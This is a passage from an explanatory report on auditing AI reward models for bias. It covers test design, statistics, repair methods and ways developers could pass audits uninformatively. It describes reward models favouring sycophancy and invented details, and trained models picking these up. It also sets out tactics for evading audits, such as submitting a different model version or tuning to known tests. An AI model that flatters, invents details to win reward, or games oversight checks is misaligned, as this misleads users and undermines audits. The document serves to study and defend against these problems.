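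An auditor should choose a test that matches how the developer uses the scorer. A scorer that filters real photographs should be tested on real photographs, but one that trains an image generator should be tested on generated images, because those are all it scores. If generated faces with darker skin also tend to have lighting that the scorer rates highly, training will favour them, whatever the reason. An auditor who wants to predict the effect of training should therefore leave the lighting difference in the test, and remove it only to explain why the scorer favours those images. The audit report should state which purpose the test served.

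Xu also tried changing body width, but this failed as a test of bias because stretching a torso distorts the picture. The scores followed the amount of distortion and had almost no relation to the width itself. Xu concludes that a test is valid only if the experimenter can change the attribute without changing the rest of the picture, the change is reversible and leaves no artefacts, and the attribute can be measured reliably.

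These conditions carry over to text fairly well. A race stated in a prompt probably meets them, but dialect meets them less well because changing the grammar can also make the text less natural. Auditors should still test dialect but report the result as weaker evidence.

### Looking for attributes nobody listed

An open search first needs candidate attributes, and one source of them is the preference data. Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break down the differences between paired answers into 32 features per dataset, of which about four were active in a typical pair. They had a language model describe each feature in words, then estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

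Some of the results would probably not be on anyone's list of attributes to test. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. The features captured about two-thirds of the predictive power of a full reward model. Where annotators had explained their choices in writing, 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

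These are correlations, as the paper says, so annotators might dislike something else that tends to accompany eco-friendly advice, such as higher prices. One experiment in the paper comes closer to a causal test. The researchers relabelled the LMArena examples in which the anti-refusal preference had led to harmful choices, and a reward model trained on the new labels scored 37% better on safety with no loss of general performance. An auditor could test any suspicious feature the same way, by changing the labels, retraining a small reward model and measuring the difference.

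Others have looked for such features inside the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the model and sorts features by whether they go along with human preference, which is again a correlation. An earlier attempt, *interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders*, did not find all the features that affected the reward and left open whether the method was better than reading what the model liked. Wang and colleagues also tried this approach at first, with little success.

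Their final method roughly automates the work of reading answers to see what the reward model scores highly. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes attributes that seem to earn a high score. The researchers test each proposal on rewritten pairs, keep the best and ask for variations. This process found triple spacing by luck. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the first proposal was spelling mistakes, which lowered the score. The next was doubled words, which lowered it even more. The third was extra spaces, which raised the score by 0.91 on average, and the last was triple spaces.

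The search produced 17 candidates across seven of the 20 topics, and ten held up on fresh prompts with both the reward model and the AI judge. One candidate was a quotation attributed to a named official, in answers about events that never happened. The researchers suspected that this was a special case of a much more serious problem that the search had missed, so they tested for any plausible invented detail. Such details raised the score by an average of 2.52 points, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means a predicted 93% chance of beating the answer without them.

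RewardExplainer trains a language model to propose attributes. The model reads two answers to the same prompt and suggests specific behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. To test whether a behaviour affects the score, a second model adds it to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower that answer's score. Proposals that pass both tests become training examples for the first model.

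Even after this training, only 38% to 48% of its proposals passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the version of the explainer. For GPT-4o without this training, the figure was 35% to 38%. Because more than half of these plausible explanations failed, an auditor should not report a proposed attribute as a finding until it has passed such a test. A pass on one pair is weak evidence, since a rewrite can move a score in the right direction by chance or through a side effect, so the auditor should repeat the test on many new pairs with the controls described above.

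*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) expresses each candidate attribute as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. Two auditors who run the same code on the same data will get the same count, which is an advantage in a regulated test. The method looks for patterns that predict the label in one part of the data and keeps those that also predict it in another part. It then edits each pattern out of the text while preserving the meaning, and checks whether the model's prediction changes.

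The last step matters because a pattern in the data may not affect the model. An auditor who checked only the data would report the same faults for every model trained on it. The researchers trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they tested, and RoBERTa on only six. When they applied the method to sentiment, neither model relied on any of the patterns found.

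Ravuru and Srivastava did not take this step for reward models. They ran only the discovery and replication stages on preference data from RewardBench 2, so the patterns they found there are leads for an auditor to test. Short rules can detect the word "never" or a bulleted list, but probably not flattery that avoids stock phrases.

All these searches depend on the texts they start from. When Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model, their proposal step found each bias most reliably when a moderate share of the sampled answers had the relevant attribute. It could not propose an attribute that no sample contained. An auditor should therefore collect answers from several checkpoints and from other developers' models, because a habit that appears in nearly every answer from one system is hard to spot without answers that lack it.

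## Turning score differences into a finding

A well-built test gives the auditor a long list of reward gaps, one for each counterfactual pair. A regulator can learn very little from a summary such as "the grader scored flattering answers 0.2 points higher", because the meaning of that figure depends on how much the gaps vary, what scale the grader uses and how the developer trains with the scores.

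### How often and by how much

The favoured rate is the share of pairs in which one version scores higher, and the average gap is how much higher it scores on average. Suppose a grader adds 0.2 points for a compliment in every pair. The favoured rate is 100%, but under the Bradley–Terry formula a gap of 0.2 means only a 55% chance that a judge would prefer the flattering answer. A grader that added 0.002 points every time would also have a favoured rate of 100%. If a grader instead added 3 points in half the pairs and subtracted 3 in the rest, the favoured rate would be 50% and the average gap zero, even though the compliment changed every score by 3 points.

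Published figures often give only one of the two measures. For goblins, OpenAI reported that creature words raised the score in 76.2% of datasets but did not say by how much. Demir and colleagues reported both measures for race and sex. The average gap was slightly larger for race, but the favoured rate was higher for sex. The average of 0.24 points for race combines larger gaps in both directions. Their averages imply that the white prompt led by about 0.54 points when it scored higher, and the black prompt by about 0.43 when it scored higher.

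Those averages compare scores across prompts, so the auditor cannot convert them with the Bradley–Terry formula. For attributes of people, the auditor should instead convert the change in the score gap between two answers, as in the earlier comparison of answers written for white and black users.

Which measure matters more depends on how the developer uses the scores. If the reward model only picks the best of several answers, or labels which of two is better for DPO, only the order of the scores matters. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two answers to why leaves change colour. The long, heavily formatted answer invents an "autumn hormone", while the short one is correct. FsfairX, an open reward model, scored the wrong answer −3.0312 and the right one −3.0468. The formula turns that gap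 into a 50.4% preference for the wrong answer, and the gap is no bigger than the smallest step one common 16-bit number format can represent at that size. But a developer who used FsfairX to label training data would still record the wrong answer as the better one.

### Why raw scores do not compare across models

Two reward models can rank every answer identically and still produce score gaps of very different sizes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1 should mean that judges prefer the higher-scored answer 73% of the time, but the scale also depends on how long training ran and whether the developer used that formula at all. A developer can also multiply every score and the drift penalty by ten and get the same trained model. A gap of 0.2 in one company's audit could therefore describe the same bias as a gap of 2 in another's.

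To compare score gaps between graders that use different scales, the auditor can divide each gap by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the grader's scores for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Suppose a compliment adds 0.2 points in a grader whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1 point in a grader whose scores have a standard deviation of 5. The second raw gap is five times as large, but it is only 0.2 standard deviations, while the first is 0.4. The ordinary answers should come from the model in training. Fein and colleagues warn that a reward model biased towards the style of its own base model may inflate the scores of a model trained from the same base, whatever the quality of its answers.

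Some training methods rescale scores in much the same way. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Demir and colleagues used, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. This can make a small score difference count as much as a large one. Suppose 8 of 16 answers contain a compliment and all 16 are otherwise equally good. The rescaled scores are about +1 with the compliment and −1 without it, whether the compliment adds 2 points or 0.02. On most prompts, other differences between the answers will outweigh a gap as small as 0.02 points, but on easy prompts, where nearly every answer is right, it may decide what training rewards.

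### From a gap to a change in behaviour

In the formula for ideal training that Christian and colleagues give, the multiplier k is one divided by the weight of the drift penalty. Suppose the score gap is 0.2, which means a judge would prefer the favoured version only 55% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, k is 10, so the gap multiplies the odds of that version by e^(10 × 0.2) = e², or about 7.4. If the starting model gives flattering and blunt answers equally often, training raises the flattering share to 88%. With a weight of 0.05, the odds go up by a factor of e⁴, about 55, and the share reaches 98%.

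The table gives the share of flattering answers after ideal training with a reward gap of 0.2.

| Share before training | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 0.1 | Penalty weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 6.9% | 35.5% |
| 10% | 11.9% | 45.1% | 85.8% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 88.1% | 98.2% |

An auditor therefore needs the penalty weight as well as the gap. Even then, the result is closer to a limit than a forecast. Demir and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.001. Taken literally, the formula would multiply the odds by e^200, and the model would include any consistently favoured feature in every answer. But they stopped training after 1,000 steps, long before that limit. Each step uses only a few answers per prompt and changes the model only slightly, and ordinary differences in quality obscure a small gap. In a commercial system, other graders may also score the feature lower.

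The formula can also underestimate a reward's effects. It implies no change on prompts where the reward does not apply, yet mentions of goblins spread to prompts without the Nerdy personality. A likely reason, according to OpenAI, is that developers reuse a model's own answers as fine-tuning examples, so later models learn habits that an earlier reward encouraged. Its staff found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

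### How much of a bias reaches the trained model

The most direct measurement comes from *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), in which Chen, Yuan and Kairouz set out to detect whether a company trains on customers' private documents. They planted rare markers in some documents and, when a marker was present, rewarded answers containing an odd pattern such as a string of emoji. These examples made up 1% of the training data. The reward models learned the preference, scoring the pattern 0.48 points higher on one dataset and 0.53 on another when the marker was present. In the trained models, the marker made the pattern only about 8% and 13% more likely.

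Chen and colleagues conclude that 17–23% of the reward model's bias reached the trained models. That percentage probably won't apply to other systems, because it is a change in log-probability divided by a gap in reward points, and rescaling the scores would change it. The variation between training runs is more useful to someone drafting a law. Chen and colleagues trained 100 small models for each dataset, half of them with the marked documents visible. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, tests of the finished models caught 67% of the affected ones on one dataset and 60% on the other. Some affected models had clearly picked up the pattern, while others looked just like unaffected ones. An auditor who tests a single finished model could easily miss a bias of this size.

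Language models can also pick up more familiar biases from reward models. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained two small language models against an open reward model and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge their answers to 100 test prompts. The share of unnecessarily long answers rose from 53% to 74% in one model and from 66% to 70% in the other. The share of sycophantic answers rose from 6% to 8% and from 6% to 11%, respectively. With so few prompts, only the rise from 53% to 74% is clearly more than chance.

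The favoured rate can be a poor guide to such changes. Shinoda and colleagues used several reward models to label preference data and trained Google's Gemma 2 on it. FsfairX chose the longer answer in 63% of pairs, and Gemma's answers became 22% longer. A much larger reward model did so in only 51% of pairs, yet Gemma's answers became 26% longer. DPO, the training method, often lengthens answers anyway, and the paired answers differed in more than length. Still, an auditor who saw the 51% would probably have expected no change in length.

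Changing political rewards can affect a model's answers on topics not used in training. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, raised the reward for conservative arguments and lowered it for liberal ones by the same amount. All three models they trained moved to the right, including on topics left out of training. The models were trained to imitate the highest-scoring answers, so the result does not depend on the details of reinforcement learning.

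The test used on the trained model also matters. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, the model that Demir and colleagues studied looked no more biased after ordinary GRPO training than before. But its open-ended answers scored lower on all four measures of equal treatment, including tone and the competence it assumed in the user. The AI judges that scored these answers agreed only modestly beyond chance, though the averages cover many prompts. An auditor who checks a finding on the trained model should read full answers.

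### How many pairs an audit needs

An auditor can detect a constant gap with half a dozen pairs. Most gaps vary, though, so the auditor has to distinguish a real tendency from luck. The table shows how many independent pairs the auditor needs to detect a given favoured rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect.

| True favoured rate | Pairs for one attribute | Pairs for each of 20 attributes |
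|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 9,330 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,490 |
| 60% | 190 | 370 |

The last column applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% risk by the number of tests. Without it, an auditor who ran 20 independent tests on an unbiased grader would have a 64% chance of reporting at least one bias. Testing 20 attributes at 1,490 pairs each takes about 30,000 pairs, or 60,000 scores. That takes little compute compared with frontier training, so cost is a weak excuse for a small sample.

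A small sample can also make a biased reward model look unbiased. With 100 pairs, an auditor would miss a true favoured rate of 55% about five times in six. A report of "no significant bias" should therefore state the smallest bias the test could reliably have detected.

The pairs have to be independent, and many comparisons drawn from few prompts are not. Demir and colleagues sensibly scored up to 16 answers per prompt, but score gaps on the same prompt tend to be similar. If their correlation were 0.5, 1,600 comparisons from 100 prompts would carry about as much information as 190 independent pairs. Any legal minimum sample size should specify the number of prompts as well as the number of comparisons.

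### Where to draw the line

With enough pairs, almost any gap becomes statistically significant. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5, about 50 pairs are enough to detect an average gap of 0.2, and about 20,000 are enough to detect one of 0.01. A law therefore needs a criterion other than statistical significance for which gaps count as a finding.

A drafter might borrow the four-fifths rule and call a grader biased if the less favoured version wins less than 80% as often as the other. With a constant gap of 0.2, the Bradley–Terry preferences are 55% and 45%, a ratio of 0.82, so the grader passes. It would fail if the gap exceeded about 0.22. But ideal training with a penalty weight of 0.1 would turn the 0.2 gap into shares of 88% and 12%, a ratio of 0.14. If the drafter used favoured rates instead, the ratio would be zero and the grader would fail, even if the constant gap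 were only 0.001. The result therefore depends on the choice of measure, even with a fixed 80% threshold.

The auditor can avoid the problem of scale by comparing the gap with the effect of a real difference in quality, because both numbers come from the same grader. To measure that effect, the auditor inserts a factual error into a set of answers and records how far the scores fall. If an error lowers the score by 2 points and a compliment raises it by 0.2, the compliment offsets a tenth of the error. If the error lowers the score by only 0.3 points, the same compliment offsets two-thirds of it, which most people would find alarming.

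Existing graders can do badly on comparisons like this. Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs from public votes in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted, but the voter preferred the shorter one. On average, five open reward models matched the voter's choice in only 33% of these pairs. Some of the votes were presumably careless, and the researchers chose cases where style and preference conflicted, but picking answers at random would still have matched about half the votes.

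The weakness of the quality comparison is that someone has to choose the error. A wrong drug dose draws a larger penalty than a misspelt name, and a developer would prefer the error that makes its bias look smallest. The comparison doesn't suit attributes such as race, since few people would accept racial bias because it was smaller than the penalty for a factual mistake. A gap can also pass the comparison and still decide the outcome whenever answers are equally good, as the GRPO example shows.

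Publishing results without setting a threshold, as in New York, avoids the risk of choosing the wrong one. But it leaves the developer free to do nothing, and few readers could tell whether a gap of 0.24 was serious. This approach makes most sense for political slant, where a legislature would struggle to agree on an acceptable figure.

For personal attributes, a better rule would be to check whether changing the person changes the preferred answer more often than a neutral paraphrase does, by more than chance would explain. For attributes of answers, such as flattery, a standards body could set the error used for comparison and how much of it a grader may let the attribute offset. The auditor should also predict how much behaviour would change at the developer's own penalty weight. If a gap exceeds either threshold, the next step is to test the trained model.

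### Repairing the grader

OpenAI responded to the goblins by removing the reward that favoured them and filtering creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. When staff noticed that the model often mentioned goblins in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company had to add a written instruction to suppress them. If a finding comes late, developers may only be able to add this kind of patch.

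If the reward model is otherwise useful, the developer can edit it instead. BiasReducer, published in September 2026, works on seven attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy. It trains a sparse autoencoder so that one feature tracks each attribute, then finds the pattern of internal activity that varies with that feature and reduces that pattern's influence on the score. It limits the size of each edit so that accuracy on ordinary preference data falls by no more than two percentage points. For a new dataset, it picks up to four edits without labels showing which answers people preferred.

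Liu and colleagues tested it on five open reward models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose by 8.3 percentage points on a test where the better answer has the plainer style, by 6.9 points on a test of superficial qualities, and by 18.0 points on the pairs from public votes. Two methods that retrained the reward models gained less than five points on each test. The 18-point gain raised accuracy from 33% to 51%, which is still only about as good as random guessing.

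The edits also helped in training. Compared with the original reward model, they reduced unnecessarily long answers from 74% to 58% in one language model and from 70% to 55% in the other. Sycophantic answers fell from 8% to 4% and from 11% to 3%, with no real loss of judged quality. The evaluator also checked for unsupported confidence, but the paper does not report the results, so this problem may have become more common.

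No single edit worked for every model. Applying the sycophancy edit everywhere raised one reward model's accuracy by about 11 points on two of the three tests, but slightly lowered another's on all three. A law should therefore require a result and let the developer choose the method.

In April 2026, Shinoda and colleagues described a different method, which finds neurons whose activity tracks five features: length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. It holds those neurons at their median values while the reward model scores an answer. This changes less than 2% of the neurons and needs no retraining. In GRM, a reward model with two billion parameters, the share of labelled pairs won by the answer with more exclamation marks fell from 68% to 62%, and the share won by the longer answer fell from 55% to 52%. These shares hardly changed in FsfairX. Training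 Gemma on GRM's corrected labels instead of the uncorrected ones shortened its answers by less than 2%.

Stronger corrections can have side effects. Shinoda and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.001 points per character from GRM's scores. This made Gemma's answers shorter than they had been before any of this training, but the average number of exclamation marks per answer rose from 0.50 to 0.66. A more flexible length correction raised it to 0.62. Neither correction had this effect with FsfairX, and a few answers with many exclamation marks could move averages this low. It should still worry an auditor that testing GRM's labels alone would have suggested an improvement, since the length penalty reduced the share of pairs won by the answer with more exclamation marks from 68% to 59%.

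Demir and colleagues found something similar with race and sex. One of their methods scores each answer under both versions of the prompt and uses the average. This reduced stereotypes, but the model began adding paragraphs of unrequested commentary about the user's race or sex. They suspect such commentary scores well under both prompts. Their best method compares answers written for different people under the same prompt, and its remaining failures were mostly unrequested comments and disclaimers.

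Side effects may be easier to control when the reward has visible parts. Gaebler and colleagues turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 items, then built a reward from a weighted sum of 89 of them. An auditor can read the weight on each item. The researchers found that their reward encouraged sycophancy, so they added a penalty for sycophancy, and the trained models became much less sensitive to users' stated opinions. When they trained on labels with a deliberate gender bias, standard reward models largely copied the bias, while the rubric passed on much less of it. Changing the political weights had little effect on how harmful the answers were. But raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models both more helpful and more harmful, because some requests are harmful.

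Repairing a grader may make something else worse, so the auditor should rerun the tests for every attribute afterward. The developer should also train at least a small model with the repaired grader before using it in a full run, because a small run may reveal new problems while the grader is still easy to change.

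## How an audit can be passed without being informative

The tests described so far work only if the auditor examines the right grader on realistic data. New York City's hiring law requires much less, and many of the audits employers have published there comply with it but give readers little idea whether the software treats applicants fairly. A developer that wanted to pass a reward-model audit without changing its reward model could exploit most of the same weaknesses and a few others.

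### What 116 hiring audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports, some of which employers or auditors later overwrote. The reports covered 116 audits, each examining one tool for one kind of job. Two of the researchers work at the American Civil Liberties Union, which had already called for tougher audits, but the team published its data and code so others could check the work. The sample leaves out employers who published nothing.

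In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none by sex alone. In 41% of the result sets with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

*Null Compliance* had reported a figure that sounds much more reassuring: 96% of the 386 ratios in its 13 distinct reports were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because each report contained about 30 ratios. If every ratio had an independent 4% chance of being low, 71% of reports would include at least one low ratio. If a law lets the company choose its headline figure, the company will probably report the share of ratios above 0.8.

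The law defines the ratio by comparing each group with the most selected one, so it can't exceed 1. Yet 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1, because auditors had combined the data in different ways or left small groups out when choosing the comparison group. An attribute audit requires far more choices of this kind.

### Test data, pooling and duplicate results

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few records for a statistically significant audit. For the remaining 9%, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind the auditor used.

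The law barely specifies what test data should look like. In one case, a Python random-number function generated the applicants' scores. Those scores don't depend on race or sex, so with enough applicants every group will score about the same, whether or not the hiring tool is biased. In another case, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate.

Historical data can be nearly as unhelpful, because an auditor may pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the tool screens 10,000 applicants, 500 of them for one employer, and women make up half of each group. That employer's settings select 60% of men and 30% of women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.5. The other employers select half of each, which brings the pooled ratio to 0.97. The employer can publish the pooled ratio as its own audit result, and applicants have no way to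 find out that its own ratio is 0.5.

Pooling may also explain why different employers posted audits with identical results. The researchers call these "silent duplicates" and think that reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably drew on the same analyses. This may be legal, but someone applying to JetBlue would reasonably assume that an audit on its website described JetBlue's hiring.

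The median-based measure for scoring tools has a similar flaw, because it ignores the cut-offs that employers set. If half of the men and half of the women score above the median, the audited ratio is 1. But an employer that interviews only the highest scorers might select 20% of the men and 10% of the women. The ratio is then 0.5, and the audit would not show it.

Companies still drew confident conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another tool's dashboard, based entirely on test data, marked every result green. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

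### How far missing data can move a result

Race or sex data was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and in several it was missing for well over half of them. The law requires auditors to report how many people they left out for this reason, but not to estimate how much including them could change the results.

Gerchick and colleagues did the calculation. If x applicants have no recorded sex, they could all be women whom the tool rejected or all be women whom it selected, which gives the limits for women's true selection rate:

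selected women / (known women + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected women + x) / (known women + x)

If a tool selects 45 of 100 women and the men's selection rate is 0.5, the impact ratio is 0.9, well above the threshold. But suppose there are also 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all of them are women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 45/150 (0.30), if none were selected, to 95/150 (0.63), if all were. Dividing by the men's rate gives an impact ratio between 0.6 and 1.27.

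Across the published audits that gave the number of missing applicants, 70% of the lower limits fell below 0.8. The true share of results below 0.8 is probably smaller, because the lower limits assume that everyone with missing data belongs to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the share fell to 28%. They doubted that assumption too, because people who decline to give their race may differ from those who give it.

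An employer can easily narrow the range, because it knows whom its tool selected even if it does not know their sex. If the tool selected 20 of the 50 applicants of unknown sex in the example, and the men's rate is still held at 0.5, the ratio must lie between 0.69 and 1.08. The researchers recommend that auditors publish selection rates for people with missing data, along with limits like these.

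A reward-model audit will rarely lack demographic data, but it may lack prompts. The same reasoning applies if an auditor requests 1,000 prompts from the training records and the developer withholds 50 as confidential. If changing the person flips the preferred answer in 19 of the other 950, the share for the full 1,000 is between 1.9% and 6.9%. The audit report should give that range instead of 2%.

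### Breaking the rules and following them badly

Some of the audits apparently broke the law. For example, the law requires employers to disclose when they first used the tool, and the researchers could not find that date in 86% of cases. But they attribute only a small part of the problems they found to breaches. The rules allow pooled records, weak test data, missing applicants and an unrealistic cut-off.

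The distinction matters to anyone drafting audit rules because the remedies differ. Stricter enforcement would have produced more dates of first use and probably more audits, but a city inspector could not have objected to most of the uninformative audits. Only better rules would have improved them. The rest of this section describes how a developer could pass a reward-model audit that reveals little, and what blocking each method would require.

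### Submitting a different version

In spring 2025, the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on the voting site LMArena was not the one people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to optimise for human preference. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had correctly labelled this one "Experimental". However, Meta had not mentioned that the results did not apply to the released model. LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the votes, adding the downloadable version and updating its policies.

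A developer could give the auditor a reward model that would pass and train with a different one. To prevent this, the law could require cryptographic fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single weight in the file changes the code completely. The training software would record the fingerprints of each reward model, its rubric and its settings whenever it loaded them. The auditor would then compute the fingerprints of the files under test and look for them in the training log, which takes minutes. The developer would also have to keep every version, but a reward model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes in a common number format, so 100 versions would fit on a single large disk.

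The log also allows a simpler check. It should contain scores the grader gave during training, so the auditor can resubmit a few hundred logged answers and see whether the scores match. If the grader is a language model using a rubric, its scores may vary, so the auditor would compare averages over repeated runs. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses platforms that show one model to auditors and another to users, and it also uses the auditor's prior knowledge to expose the difference.

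*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, June 2025) describes a prototype that runs the audit inside a trusted execution environment, a shielded part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The hardware then signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data to the result, and the statement is stored in a public log. This keeps the tests hidden from the developer and the model's weights hidden from the auditor.

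The prototype worked on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, but it was slow and expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without the shielding and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. Scoring 60,000 answers of 500 tokens each would cost about $1,700, which is little for a frontier developer, but it would take one machine about six months. Schnabl and colleagues expect suitable graphics processors to cut the extra cost to as little as five times that of ordinary use. Everyone would still have to trust the hardware's maker, and very large graders might not fit, since the technology did not support several graphics processors at once.

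A developer could still forge the log, but that is riskier than exploiting a vague rule. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) assume in *Adversarial Multiplicity* that companies will generally avoid fabrications that could bring severe penalties, while describing questionable choices in broad terms such as "post-processing" or "model search". A fingerprint prevents such vagueness about submitting the wrong file, because the developer must either admit it or lie.

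### Choosing easy prompts

A developer that supplies the audit prompts can make a biased reward model look fair. Suppose that changing the user's race changes which answer scores higher in 10% of cases where two answers are close in quality, and never when one is clearly better. If half of the training prompts produce close answers, the rate across all training prompts is 5%. An audit that uses only questions with one obviously right answer will find a rate of 0%, even though all its scores are accurate.

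The auditor can fix this by drawing prompts and answers at random from the training records. Drawing the sample is easy, but the records may include users' private conversations and material that the developer regards as a trade secret, so the auditor may have to work on the developer's premises or accept prompts with names removed. The records must also be complete, since a random sample from a list that the developer has already trimmed is no better than a hand-picked one. The auditor can check this by comparing the number of records with the number expected from the training steps and answers per step in the configuration files.

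New York's experience suggests that a law should allow artificial prompts only in addition to real ones. Artificial prompts are sometimes needed because real prompts may rarely mention a disability or use a particular dialect. But the audit report should give separate results for real and artificial prompts, and describe how the auditor made the artificial ones in enough detail that nobody could pass off random numbers as a test.

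### Tuning to a known test

Companies sometimes fix only what they know an inspector will see. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were using to look for scams, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found. The regulators then found fewer scams, although Meta had not begun checking advertisements systematically.

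The paper also calculates how few answers a company needs to change to pass an audit when it answers the auditor's questions itself. If an auditor sends 400 cases, half from each of two groups, and the company's selection rates for the groups differ by one percentage point more than the rules allow, changing two answers is enough to pass. If the auditor has planted five cases with known answers, and the company has an 80% chance of failing to recognise each one, the auditor has about a 2% chance of catching the change.

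Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the real test inside a larger one. The company records its model's answers to, say, 2,000 cases. The auditor then looks up 400 of them with a cryptographic method that hides which ones from the company. By the paper's formula, about 220 false answers would give the company a 95% chance of passing, and with five planted cases the auditor would then catch it about 37% of the time. Each lookup takes milliseconds for a data set of this size, so the main burden is answering five times as many questions.

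That improvement depends on how confident the company wants to be of passing. A company willing to accept an even chance would need only about ten false answers among the 2,000, the same proportion as two in 400, and the planted cases would catch it no more often than before. In the paper's simulations on three data sets, hiding the test often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but it helped very little when one group was much smaller than the other.

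In a reward-model audit, two prompts that differ only in the words "black" and "white" are obviously a test, even when the auditor hides them in a larger set. A developer that reports the scores itself could find each such pair and give both prompts the same score. It is safer for the auditor to run the fingerprinted grader on a machine that the developer does not control, where nobody can alter individual scores.

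The developer could then only tune the grader itself, by training it on the auditor's pairs or similar ones. There is good evidence that such tuning works. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained language models with different amounts of data from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. Raising the share of this data in the training mix from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on a test resembling the site from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site, but this was a controlled experiment.

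The auditor should therefore keep the pairs secret and write new ones for each audit. Generating text takes little work, but people still have to check a sample for fairness. New wording may not be enough, so the auditor should also change some of the topics and the ways of expressing each attribute. On LMArena, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month, so a developer could prepare for part of a "new" test by studying the last one.

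If the auditor replaced the whole test each year, results couldn't be compared from one year to the next, so it should reuse part of the old test. Comparing results on old and new pairs can also reveal tuning. The developer knows the fixed pairs because it runs them at every checkpoint to find out whether a new audit is due. If the preferred answer flips in 1% of those pairs but in 6% of equally difficult new ones, the grader has probably been tuned to the fixed pairs.

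### Preparing for a known date

Under Local Law 144, employers arrange their own audits and can choose when to have them. A developer with the same freedom could have its reward model audited before adding a signal that it expects would fail the audit.

Most inspections require surprise visits to prevent the inspected party from preparing only what will be checked. This is easier to prevent in an audit of reward models, because the developer can save copies of its graders automatically during training and the auditor can choose among them afterwards. The developer then cannot know during training which versions will be checked. Suppose a run has 50 saved versions and ten of them are biased. An auditor who picks three at random has about a 50% chance of including at least one biased version, and an auditor who picks ten has about a 92% chance.

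The extra work mainly takes the auditor's time, and starting with a shorter test could save some of it. Some of the random checks should take place during training, because waiting until it ends would leave the developer less time to repair a fault.

### Leaving the important component out

An audit of one stage can be accurate and still miss what happens at others. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) shows this with Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the agency's registrants and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93 with no statistically significant gap. An audit limited to these totals would have cleared the system. Examining the whole process revealed five disparities, including an impact ratio of 0.786 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs. Pay gaps between women and men also persisted within 15 of 20 sectors.

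A developer with many graders could submit only the most neutral one. The auditor can prevent this by testing every listed grader that could affect a named attribute, and then testing their combined score at the weights used in training. For 20 attributes, testing ten graders instead of one raises the number of scores from 60,000 to 600,000. The human work grows more slowly, because the auditor can reuse most of the same pairs for all ten.

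Moving a preference into data filtering would be harder to notice. Suppose a reward model scores flattering and blunt answers alike, but a quality filter chooses which answers the model in training will imitate. If the filter keeps 90% of the flattering answers and 60% of the blunt ones, an even mixture becomes 60% flattering. Every reward model could pass its audit while the trained model still learned to flatter.

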